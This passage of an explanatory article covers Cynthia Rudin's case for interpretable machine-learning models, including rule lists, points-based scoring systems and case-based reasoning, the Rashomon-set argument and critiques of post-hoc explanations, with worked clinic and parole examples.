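# Rudin's three challenges for interpretable models: logical conditions, linear modelling and case-based reasoning

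## What the three challenges ask for

Interpretable machine learning builds predictive models that people can follow from input to output. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that decisions such as those on parole and medical treatment should rest on these models. Her expanded 2019 version set out three technical challenges. Each requires an algorithm to do something people had long done by hand: write if-then rules, draw up a table of points, or judge a new case by its similarity to past ones.

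### Models, black boxes and explanations

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. A clinic that wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments might use features such as the patient's age, the number of days between booking and appointment, the number of appointments missed last year, and whether the patient has confirmed by phone. A binary feature, such as "under 30", takes only the values 0 and 1.

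An algorithm builds the model from training data, here past appointments whose outcome the clinic knows. A loss function measures how badly the model does on them. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong prediction and 0 to a right one, so a model that errs on 14 of 100 training cases has an average loss of 0.14. Other loss functions penalize confident mistakes more than less confident ones. A low training loss alone is weak evidence that the model will predict new cases well, since it may have learned patterns that appear in the training data only by chance. The clinic therefore sets aside other past cases as test data, which are not used in training, and counts the model's errors on them.

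Interpretability has no such measure. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that one can check a prediction against the true outcome, but nobody knows what the true explanation looks like. Rudin gives up on an all-purpose definition. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained, either to make it useful to someone or to make it respect what is known about the domain. For example, the clinic could require monotonicity, meaning that the predicted risk never falls as the number of missed appointments rises. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a later survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), turned this into the principle that an interpretable model obeys domain-specific constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Interpretability under this definition is a matter of degree, ranging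 from models in which a reader can see how all the variables act together to models with only a light constraint or two.

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box, the opposite of an interpretable model. Some are too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, and others are secret because a company owns the formula. If a complicated model is public, an outsider at least knows which variables go in and what general form the calculation takes, whereas with a secret model they may not even be able to submit test cases. Rudin thinks COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret but not complicated. She adds that secrecy leads to complicated models, because competitors could easily reconstruct a short formula from its outputs.

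A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a black box's predictions, made after training. Molnar and colleagues describe one common type, the surrogate model. An analyst runs cases through the black box, trains a small tree or linear formula to reproduce its outputs, and then interprets the small model instead of the large one. For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the prediction. Rudin objects that such an account may not match the calculation behind the prediction, and she would rather call it a summary of predictions than an explanation.

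Researchers still don't agree on terminology. Molnar and colleagues use "interpretable machine learning" for both building readable models and explaining unreadable ones. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, separate the two much as Rudin does. They use "transparency" and "interpretability" for models that people can inspect directly, and "explainability" for techniques that produce reasons afterwards. They find no universal agreement on what makes a model interpretable, although researchers generally accept small rule lists, trees and scores as comprehensible.

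### The challenges, with an example of each form

The first challenge concerns logical models, which consist of statements joined by "if-then", "and" and "or". Decision trees belong here, and so do rule lists, in which the first rule that fits a case makes the prediction. A rule list for the clinic might read:

- IF the patient missed two or more appointments last year, THEN predict a miss.
- ELSE IF the patient is under 30 AND booked more than 30 days ahead, THEN predict a miss.
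- ELSE predict attendance.

For example, a 24-year-old patient might have booked 45 days ahead, missed one appointment last year and not confirmed. The first rule does not fit but the second does, so the model predicts a missed appointment. Anyone at the reception desk could check this reasoning. Finding the best such list is harder. Rudin asks for algorithms that solve logical modelling problems in a reasonable amount of time on practical datasets, which means finding the best model overall or something close to it. Since the 1980s, most programs have built trees greedily, adding whichever condition looks best at the moment and never going back to repair a bad choice, so nobody can tell how much better a tree of the same size might have been.

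The second challenge concerns scoring systems, which are linear models with few terms and small whole-number coefficients. The user adds up points:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one appointment last year | +2 |
| Booked more than 30 days ahead | +1 |
| Confirmed by phone | −2 |

The same patient scores 3, so if the clinic predicts a miss at 2 points or more, the prediction is again a miss. A phone call would lower the total to 1 and reverse the prediction. A risk score adds a second table that converts each total into a probability. Rudin asks for computationally efficient algorithms for building such systems, ideally ones that can solve problems ten times as large to optimality as current methods can. "Size" here probably means the number of variables, since she says the best methods of the time could already handle any sample size but only a moderate number of variables.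 In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical range at tens of variables, so a tenfold gain would mean hundreds.

The third challenge asks researchers to define interpretability for each specific domain and then create methods that fit the definition. Rudin's example is computer vision, where she finds no clear definition to start from. Her proposed solution is case-based reasoning, which decides a new case by comparing it with known past ones. The clinic could do this too. Suppose it keeps two past patients on file. One was 52, booked 60 days ahead, had missed three appointments the year before, did not confirm, and failed to turn up. The other was 22, booked the day before, had missed none, confirmed, and came. On four yes-or-no questions (under 30, more than 30 days ahead, any missed appointment, confirmed), the new patient matches the 52-year-old on three and the 22-year-old on one.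 The model therefore predicts a miss, and the older patient's record is the reason. For a photograph, the model would compare parts of pictures, such as the wavy edge of a new leaf with the similar edge of a stored oak leaf.

Progress on the two sparse-model challenges is fairly easy to measure by computing time and number of features. To measure progress on the third, someone must first define what counts as interpretable in the domain, and Rudin allows that the definition may differ even between two applications of computer vision.

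### What people had made by hand

Rudin groups the three challenges because people had been making interpretable models for these problems by hand for decades, and she wants algorithms to produce models of the same kind. A machine-learned model should look as if a person had made it and be as accurate as any other model.

The precedent for logical models is the expert system, a program whose if-then rules people wrote by hand. Rudin dates these programs to the 1970s, but the 2021 survey she co-wrote dates them to the 1950s. Rudin and colleagues credit Morgan and Sonquist with developing the first decision-tree algorithm, which learned rules from data, in 1963.

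Rudin traces scoring systems back to the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), Hornell Hart had suggested in 1923 that parole boards score each candidate and tabulate how often men with each score broke their parole. Burgess did this with the records of 3,000 men from three Illinois prisons. He sorted them by 21 items, such as type of offence and number of associates, and gave a man one point for each item on which men in the same category had violated parole less often than average. Rudin describes the points as adding to the predicted risk, but they counted in the man's favour. In Burgess's published table, 1.5% of the 68 men with 16 to 21 points violated parole, against 76% of the 25 men with 2 to 4 points.

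The objections to Burgess's score anticipated much of the later technical work. Critics complained almost immediately that it gave every item equal weight. George Vold compared weighted and unweighted scores for Minnesota parolees and found that they ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Lloyd Ohlin later showed that 12 items predicted as well as the original 21. Accuracy was the main problem. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan examined 22 published parole tables and found that, on average, they cut prediction errors by only 16% compared with forecasting the most common outcome for everyone. Schuessler blamed the available items rather than the method of tabulation, because the items did not separate violators sharply from the rest. If he was right, a better algorithm would have improved predictions only to a limited extent.

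The score's readable form did not make its contents defensible either. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the score to the belief that some people are criminals by birth. The factors Burgess considered included race or nationality and a "social type" with values such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. Illinois used his tool in parole decisions for decades.

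For images, Rudin names no hand-made model as a precedent and cites only the way specialists explain themselves. When asked why a picture shows a certain species, an expert points out parts of the image and says why they matter. Rudin and colleagues give the example of ornithologists, who look for particular features on a bird and compare them with those of known species. The challenge is to build a neural network that reaches its decision through such comparisons, so that the calculation itself is the explanation.

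### The common problem behind them

Rudin and colleagues write the general task as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f, z_i) \; + \; C \cdot P(f)$$

$$\text{where } f \text{ must also meet every fixed constraint}$$

Here *f* is a candidate model and 𝓕 is the family it belongs to, for instance all rule lists over the clinic's features. Each *z*ᵢ is one of the *n* training cases together with its outcome, and *L* is the loss function, so the first term is the average training loss. The penalty *P* grows as the model becomes harder to read, and could be its count of rules. The constant *C* sets how much the penalty counts relative to the training loss. A model can make up for a penalty with a lower loss, but a constraint excludes every model that violates it, however accurate. For example, a constraint can exclude any model whose predicted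 risk falls as missed appointments rise. The choice of family is already a constraint of this kind.

When the penalty counts terms, Rudin writes the constant as λ and interprets it as the training error one would accept to make the model one term smaller. Suppose λ is 0.01, and the clinic has a six-rule list that errs on 14% of training cases and a three-rule list that errs on 16%. Adding the penalty to the error gives 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20 for the longer list and 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19 for the shorter one, so the shorter list is better. If λ is 0.005 instead, the totals are 0.17 and 0.175, and the longer list is better. The user can set λ by deciding how much accuracy a shorter model is worth, or choose it by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on part of the data and checking each result on the rest. Rudin and colleagues would still accept a slightly higher total for a model that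 its users find more helpful.

The problem is easy to state but hard to solve. Vidal and Ferry note that *p* features allow 2ᵖ possible subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 features, without counting the ways to combine the features in each subset. Many problems of this type are hard in the worst case, but the instances that arise in practice may still be solvable. General-purpose solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, a large class of these problems, have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware combined.

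The penalty in the first two challenges measures sparsity, meaning how few rules, leaves or nonzero coefficients a model has. Rudin argues for sparsity on psychological grounds, since people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. A sparse model is also easier to check for typing errors and to test with what-if questions. Molnar and colleagues observe that even a tree or a linear model stops being interpretable in any useful sense if the tree is deep or the linear model has hundreds of features. But the smallest model is not always the clearest. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier warnings that people distrust an account too simple for its subject, and mention loan models that combine several small sub-models, such as one for length of credit and another for history of default.

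Sparsity works for tables because each column, such as age or a count of missed appointments, means something by itself. A model that uses four columns therefore uses four facts a reader can understand. A pixel has no such meaning, because the same position may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so a classifier that relied on a handful of pixels would be sparse but not understandable. An image model has to construct its own features first, inside the network, and few people could follow that step in full. Rudin and colleagues ask only that a person can recognise what the network has picked out, and that the network then combines these features by a calculation a person can follow, usually a sparse weighted sum.

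Rudin offered the three challenges as examples of three classes of problem and said the set was far from exhaustive. The 2021 survey lists ten challenges. Sparse logical models and scoring systems are still the first two, and case-based reasoning is fourth, after generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The rest include separating the concepts inside a neural network, reducing data to a few dimensions for display, building in physical or causal laws, mapping the whole set of near-best models, and interpretable reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Several of these would have fitted under the third challenge as Rudin first worded it, since physical laws, like comparisons between birds, are domain-specific constraints.

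## Rudin's reasons for building interpretable models, and how to choose a form

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the expanded version of her 2018 paper, Rudin rejects training a black box and explaining it afterwards for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. This approach is easier than building an interpretable model, but she argues that the explanations mislead people and that black boxes are rarely needed, because an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists.

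### How a separate explanation can mislead

If people still need a black box, any explanation of it must differ from it somewhere, because an explanation that matched it perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

That conclusion goes too far. A clinic that runs both models can see where their predictions differ and ignore the explanation in those cases, although when the predictions agree, it still cannot tell whether the models reached them in the same way. The argument also works best against surrogates, which imitate the whole black box. A narrower statement, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified for the loan", can be exactly true of a black box without replacing it.

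This problem is central to Rudin's account of the dispute over COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. According to Rudin, its reporters approximated the scores with a linear model, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

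An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a score depends only on age, with 8 points at age 20 and 2 points at both 40 and 60. In the data, half of group A are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. An analyst who fits a linear formula could get this:

$$\text{score} = 2 + 3 \times [\text{in group A}] - 0.15 \times (\text{age} - 40)$$

The formula reproduces every score in the data exactly, yet it adds 3 points for group membership, which is not a factor in the real score. A 40-year-old from group A would reveal the mistake because the formula gives 5 and the real score is 2, but the data contain no such person.

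Rudin's criticism does not clear COMPAS of bias. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that its dependence on race was still unclear, and a score that never uses race can make more mistakes about one racial group than another. If the company had published the formula, anyone could at least have checked whether race was an input.

An explanation of how a model classified an image may be correct but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class, and researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label looks just as convincing. *Towards Compositional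 Interpretability for XAI* (2024) adds that post-hoc explanations are often not unique and can even seem adjustable at will.

Counterfactual explanations avoid some of these faults. They name a small change in the input that would reverse the prediction, as in the loan example, and a company can give them without revealing its formula. Rudin objects that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one for the applicant. One person might prefer to cut debt by $5,000 and raise savings by half, and another to find a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender would have to know how hard each change would be for the applicant, which is difficult to find out and may shift once the applicant starts trying.

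### Facts outside the data and errors within it

People who make serious decisions often know things that the model does not take into account. Rudin reports that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must weigh it themselves, and she thinks many may not know this. Even a judge who knows cannot tell how much a serious charge should raise a score whose calculation is secret. A receptionist using the clinic's points table from the previous section, on hearing that a patient's car has broken down, can see that no line covers transport. They can decide whether the news matters as much as, say, a booking made more than 30 days ahead, which counts for one point.

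Long questionnaires also invite typing errors. If each of *k* entries has a probability *q* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

Rudin counts more than 130 inputs to COMPAS. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% for a form with five entries. Not every error changes the decision, and a single error may matter more in a short model, since a wrong answer about missed appointments moves the clinic's total by two points. But people can check five entries far more easily than 130. Rudin says that data-entry errors seem to be common in COMPAS and sometimes determine bail decisions, so two people with identical histories may be treated differently.

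A readable model can also help people find mistakes in the training data. Rudin began working on the subject through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models and then reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly, because the team discovered errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that power engineers could comment on the simple models and help to correct the dataset. This is her own account of one project, and post-hoc explanations can sometimes reveal such problems too. She mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine.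 She acknowledges that an explanation of the black box would also have revealed this.

Rudin argues that black boxes persist partly because companies profit from them. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income to a free table of points, and it does not suffer the consequences when a prediction is wrong. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter rated the air as good when other models predicted dangerous air and people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

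Defenders of secrecy also say that people would game a published formula. Rudin replies that gaming a well-designed score would require real improvement, so anyone who raised their credit score would have become more creditworthy. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives an example of borrowers raising their score without becoming more creditworthy. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its scores by logistic regression, a linear method, and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by regularly asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, although they are no better able to repay.

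### The Rashomon argument

These objections would carry less weight if black boxes predicted much better. Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed one, and she offers a technical reason why. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set collects these models:

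$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

𝓕 is again the family of models and *L̂* the average training loss. *f̂* is the best model in the family, and θ is the extra loss one accepts. If the clinic's best model is wrong on 14% of cases and θ is 0.02, the set contains every model in the family that is wrong on at most 16%.

Rudin's argument then runs as follows:

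1. The data are finite and the outcomes uncertain, so many different models predict about as well as the best one.
2. If this set of good models is large and varied, simple functions closely approximate some of its members.
3. A simple function that closely approximates a good model predicts almost as well.
4. Therefore an accurate and interpretable model often exists.

For real data, it is a conjecture that a large set of good models contains a simple one. Rudin says only that such a set "probably" contains interpretable models. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) proved that it does if the loss changes gradually as the model changes and every good complex model has a simple model within a fixed distance. We can picture the good models as a region on a map and the simple models as dots. If no point in the region is more than a kilometre from a dot,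 then every circle of that radius inside the region contains a dot. The more separate circles the region can hold, the more simple models it must contain. But if all the dots lie in one corner of the map, even a large region may contain none.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They also consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. But in their experiments with real data, even a "large" Rashomon set made up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all the models, so a random sample of any practical size would miss it. The argument therefore depends on simple models being well spread among the complex ones, as the distance condition assumes.

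Semenova and colleagues ran five common algorithms on 38 public datasets to see whether real data behave as the theory suggests. Two of the algorithms, logistic regression and the greedy tree-building method CART, produce fairly simple models. The others were random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, and support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. The researchers estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling decision trees seven levels deep, with a margin of 5 percentage points. Wherever the set was large, all five algorithms performed within about 5 points of each other, and their results carried over to test data. But the algorithms also performed alike on some datasets where the measured set was small. Semenova and colleagues regard these results as evidence for their conjecture, not proof. A difference of 5 points can also matter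 a great deal in a medical or parole decision.

The theory did not explain why Rashomon sets should be large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute their size to noise, meaning chance in the outcomes. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job, which is not recorded in the data. Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases. If each error counts as 1, the variance of the loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance flips 20% of the outcomes, the error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. The training loss then predicts performance on new cases less reliably. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation will switch to a simpler family, such as shallower trees. Good models make up a larger fraction of that family, because the number of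 bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones with each added level. By the earlier argument, an even simpler model may then do well.

Semenova and colleagues proved the claim about shallow trees under certain assumptions and checked it on real data. Across 19 datasets, the fraction of good models fell as tree depth increased from one to seven and as the number of features in linear models increased from one to four. For the linear models, they counted distinct patterns of predictions. When they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. They say that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is still mostly experimental, and that the link may not hold for loss functions that a single extreme case can dominate.

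*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that the argument holds even if a complex process generated the data, since an analyst must still simplify to avoid fitting the noise. Noise therefore takes away the advantage of complex models over simple ones. According to the 2023 analysis, the gap between training and test performance shrinks as the number of training cases grows, so this effect should be weaker on very large datasets.

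Unlike Rudin, Breiman concluded that accurate models generally had to be complex. In her 2025 paper, Rudin suggests that he was comparing black boxes with straight-line models and greedily built trees, which are simpler than they need to be. In a straight-line model, the predicted risk must change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas in a generalised additive model it can fall and then level off. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in a published comment that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman regarded this as an exception.

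The same paper limits the argument to noisy problems. Recognising objects in photographs is different, because a photograph that contains a chair is always labelled "chair" and chance plays no part in the outcome. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise, and that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. The argument therefore supports her first two challenges, which concern tables of features, much more than her third, case-based reasoning, where image models need separate evidence.

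### Objections and replies

Lipton doubts that any class of model is inherently interpretable. He notes that people may call a model transparent when a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, when each feature and parameter has a plain meaning, or when they understand the training algorithm, for instance because they can prove that it reaches a unique solution. A compact neural network may be easier to work through than a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list. Rudin can accept this, since she requires limits on the model and does not call every tree interpretable.

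Another of his examples applies to small models too. The weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A reader who took a positive weight at face value would think vaccination causes flu. Rudin answers that a predictive model need not describe causes. Past crimes help predict future ones, she says, but do not cause them. This is a fair reply about what the model computes, but people who use a points table may still mistake the points for causes.

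*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes a related objection to linear models. In one comparison on mortality data, only age and body-mass index should have mattered. As the true relationship became more curved, a sparse linear model used irrelevant features to make up for its poor fit. The paper concludes that boosted trees can be more interpretable than a linear model of the same accuracy. The invented group in the COMPAS example gained its 3 points in the same way. Rudin could answer that this counts against straight lines and not against readable models in general. A scoring system can roughly follow a curve by giving separate points for "aged 18 to 24" and "aged 40 or over".

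Small trees have a different weakness. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that the path through a decision tree can contain any number of redundant conditions. The clinic's rule list predicts a miss for patients who missed two or more appointments, and for those under 30 who booked more than 30 days ahead. If the clinic draws this as a tree that tests age first, a 24-year-old who missed three appointments reaches the prediction through "under 30" and "two or more missed", although age made no difference. A tree that tests missed appointments first has four leaves instead of five, and this patient's path has only one condition. But a 24-year-old who missed one appointment and booked 45 days ahead now passes through "fewer than two missed", which made no difference to the prediction either. A penalty on size reduces this redundancy but doesn't remove it. The path still records the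 calculation accurately, but a patient who asks for the reason may need a shorter answer.

Defenders of post-hoc explanation have a strong practical point, because hospitals and courts already own systems they cannot rebuild. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that people can explain such systems only after they are built. It also cites Bell and colleagues, who studied two public-policy problems and found that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes. But it warns that the mere presence of an explanation can persuade people, whether or not the explanation is true. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges that pessimism about these methods now prevails in medicine and beyond.

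An imperfect explanation may still help. Lipton observes that a diagnostic model could point a doctor to similar past cases without revealing how it works. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) calls an explanation useful if it helps predict the underlying pattern accurately. In a test on synthetic data, the language model GPT-4o made predictions using explanations with different amounts of noise. One measure of its error was 0.98 with 1% noise, 1.84 with 5% and 3.36 with 10%. Small flaws did limited damage, but the error more than tripled by 10% noise, which gives some support to Rudin's worry about explanations that are right nine times out of ten. The test did not measure how useful people found the explanations.

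The Rashomon effect also creates a difficulty for Rudin, because when many models fit equally well, a small change in the data may lead an algorithm to a completely different tree. Critics have long complained about this instability, but Rudin considers it an advantage, because experts can choose the tree they find clearest or add constraints without losing accuracy. She notes that not all researchers agree. The choice of tree matters because two equally accurate trees may treat the same defendant differently.

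Rudin concedes that interpretable models take a lot of work to build. Explanation methods usually rely on derivatives, which make the computation easy, whereas finding the best small model can be very hard. A domain expert must define what counts as interpretable and help construct the features, and many organisations have no analyst with the necessary training. Rudin and colleagues add that a readable model always reveals problems in the data, which delays its use, and that the definition of interpretability may need several revisions. Rudin replies that, in high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the extra work. This is plausible for parole or surgery, but much less so for choosing which advertisement to show.

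### Choosing a form

An analyst should therefore begin by asking whether anyone needs to understand the model. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising. They say the same of tasks where people can check or correct the output, such as tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan, and of cases where the model is completely reliable and the explanation would be trivial. Reliability alone is not enough, because even if a self-driving car works very well, someone will need to know what went wrong after a crash.

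The analyst next checks whether the data form a table or are raw, like pixels, sound samples and the words of a text, since sparsity makes sense mainly for tables. With a table, the analyst can run several standard algorithms before searching for an interpretable model. Similar results from simple and complex methods suggest, but do not guarantee, that the search is worthwhile. If a black box does clearly better, the analyst can use its score as a target for the interpretable model.

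The choice of form then depends on the data and on how people will use the model. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, sort prediction methods into four families: logical models, linear combinations, case-based reasoning and neural networks. The first three correspond to Rudin's challenges. The following guide is based on the rules of thumb that Rudin and colleagues give:

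| Data and use | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| A table of categories that interact, or several possible outcomes | Rule list, decision tree or rule set |
| A table of features, for a decision that people make by hand | Scoring system |
| Continuous measurements, such as large sets of medical records, with interactions between at most two features | Generalised additive model |
| Images, sound and other raw data, or any problem where people reason from past cases | Case-based model |

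Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose patients under 30 tend to miss appointments they booked far ahead, while older patients tend to miss those they booked at short notice. Two rules can express this:

- IF the patient is under 30 AND booked more than 30 days ahead, THEN predict a miss.
- IF the patient is 30 or over AND booked 30 days ahead or less, THEN predict a miss.

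No points table with one line for age and one for booking time can do the same. If being under 30 earns *a* points and booking far ahead earns *b*, the two groups that miss appointments score *a* + *b* and 0, and the two that attend score *a* and *b*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b*, so no threshold can separate one pair from the other. The clinic would have to add a line for patients who are both under 30 and book far ahead. With many such combinations, the table would lose its main advantage, which is that people can memorise it and add up the points without a computer.

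A rule list or tree also handles several outcomes easily, since each rule or leaf can name a different one, such as "attends", "cancels" or "fails to appear". A scoring system is more convenient when users want to see how much each fact contributes, or to adjust the total for something they know that isn't in the data. For raw data, a case-based model lets users look at the past examples behind a prediction. It also suits tabular data if the decision-makers already reason from earlier cases.

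When only the person affected by a decision needs a reason for it, the whole model need not be small. Rudin gives the example of a lender that must justify refusals but not approvals. The lender could use a set of rules, such as "credit history too short and at least one bad past trade", and refuse a loan if any one of them applies. Even if the set contained hundreds of rules, the lender would have to show a rejected applicant only one that applied. An auditor checking the whole policy would still have to read them all.

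After choosing a form, the analyst fits the model, reviews it with domain experts, corrects the data and refits the model. If it still isn't accurate enough, the analyst can allow a few more rules or points, try another form from the table, or accept a model that people can only partly understand. For tabular data, Rudin and colleagues generally prefer a model whose whole calculation people can understand.

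## Building a model from logical conditions

Logical models commonly take the form of rule lists, decision trees or rule sets. Any of these can be rewritten as another. An algorithm that builds one has to choose which conditions to use, how to arrange them and when to stop adding them.

### Three forms of the same model

A rule list applies its rules in order, and the first one that fits gives the prediction. A decision tree tests one condition at a time, and each result determines which condition comes next, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The rules in a rule set have no order, and the set predicts "yes" if at least one of them fits and "no" otherwise.

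The clinic's rule list from the first section predicts a miss for patients who missed two or more appointments last year, and for patients under 30 who booked more than 30 days ahead. As a tree, it reads:

- Did the patient miss two or more appointments last year? If so, predict a miss.
- If not, is the patient under 30? If they are 30 or over, predict attendance.
- If they are under 30, did they book more than 30 days ahead? If so, predict a miss. If not, predict attendance.

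To turn a tree into a list, an analyst writes one rule for each path from the first question to a leaf. This tree has four leaves, so the list has four rules until the analyst merges those that predict attendance into a final "else". Turning a list into a tree is even easier. Rudin and colleagues describe a rule list as a one-sided tree, in which every question has a leaf on one side, although a single question may combine several conditions.

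For a rule set, the analyst keeps only the paths that end in a predicted miss: "missed two or more" OR "missed fewer than two AND under 30 AND booked more than 30 days ahead". The analyst can drop "missed fewer than two", because patients who missed two or more already fit the first rule. This works only when the earlier rules make the same prediction. If the list began with "IF the patient confirmed by phone, THEN predict attendance", each later rule would apply only to patients who had not confirmed, and the analyst would have to add that condition to every rule in the set.

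According to *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), rule lists can express more than decision trees of the same size, where size means a tree's depth or the number of conditions in a list's longest rule. Any tree that is three questions deep can be converted into a list whose rules have at most three conditions, but some lists with rules that short can only be converted into deeper trees.

The best-known machine-learned rule list comes from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed. They ran it on records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years. In slightly different words, the list is:

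- IF the person is male and aged 18 to 20, THEN predict an arrest.
- ELSE IF the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest.
- ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest.
- ELSE predict no arrest.

Three invented people show how the rules apply. Daniel is 19 and has no prior offences. The first rule fits him, so the model predicts an arrest. Maria is 22 and has one prior offence. She is too old for the first rule and has too few offences for the second and third, so the model predicts no arrest. Robert is 46 and has five prior offences. The third rule fits him, so the model predicts an arrest.

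Anyone can see what would change these predictions. If Daniel had a twin sister with the same clean record, the model would predict no arrest for her, and it would predict none for him once he turned 21. A court might object to the use of sex and age, and Rudin lists sex as an optional input to the model. All three rules predict an arrest, so their order makes no difference and the list is also a rule set. Angelino and colleagues warn that people cannot base policy on such a list, because it does not describe causes or account for the consequences of wrong predictions.

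### Turning numbers into conditions

Many of these algorithms accept only binary features, so an analyst must first turn each numeric feature into yes-or-no conditions such as "age at least 25". To keep every possible split of the training data, the analyst can put a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. If the patients are aged 19, 22, 30 and 41, the thresholds are 20.5, 26 and 35.5. Any other threshold between 22 and 30 would divide these patients the same way as 26.

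The drawback is the number of conditions. If age takes 60 different values, it produces 59 conditions, and every added condition multiplies the number of possible models. Analysts therefore often use only a few thresholds, either round numbers or cut points that divide the data into equal parts. Suppose 60 of 100 patients under 25 miss their appointments, compared with 20 of 100 aged 25 to 30. With a threshold at 25, the model predicts a miss for the younger group and attendance for the older one, and makes 40 + 20 = 60 mistakes. If the lowest threshold is 31, the model can't separate the two groups, so it predicts attendance for all 200 patients and makes 80 mistakes. No search algorithm can avoid the 20 extra mistakes without a lower threshold.

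A less obvious loss comes from a shortcut called bucketization. The analyst sorts the cases by one feature and allows a threshold only where neighbouring cases have different outcomes, because a cut between two patients who both attended seems to separate nothing. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, proved that this shortcut can make the best possible tree worse. In their two-feature example, it lowered the best accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%, and three exact algorithms produced the same two figures.

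Six invented patients are enough to show why:

| Days booked ahead | Age | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | Attended |
| 10 | 30 | Missed |
| 15 | 70 | Attended |
| 20 | 20 | Attended |
| 25 | 60 | Missed |
| 30 | 50 | Attended |

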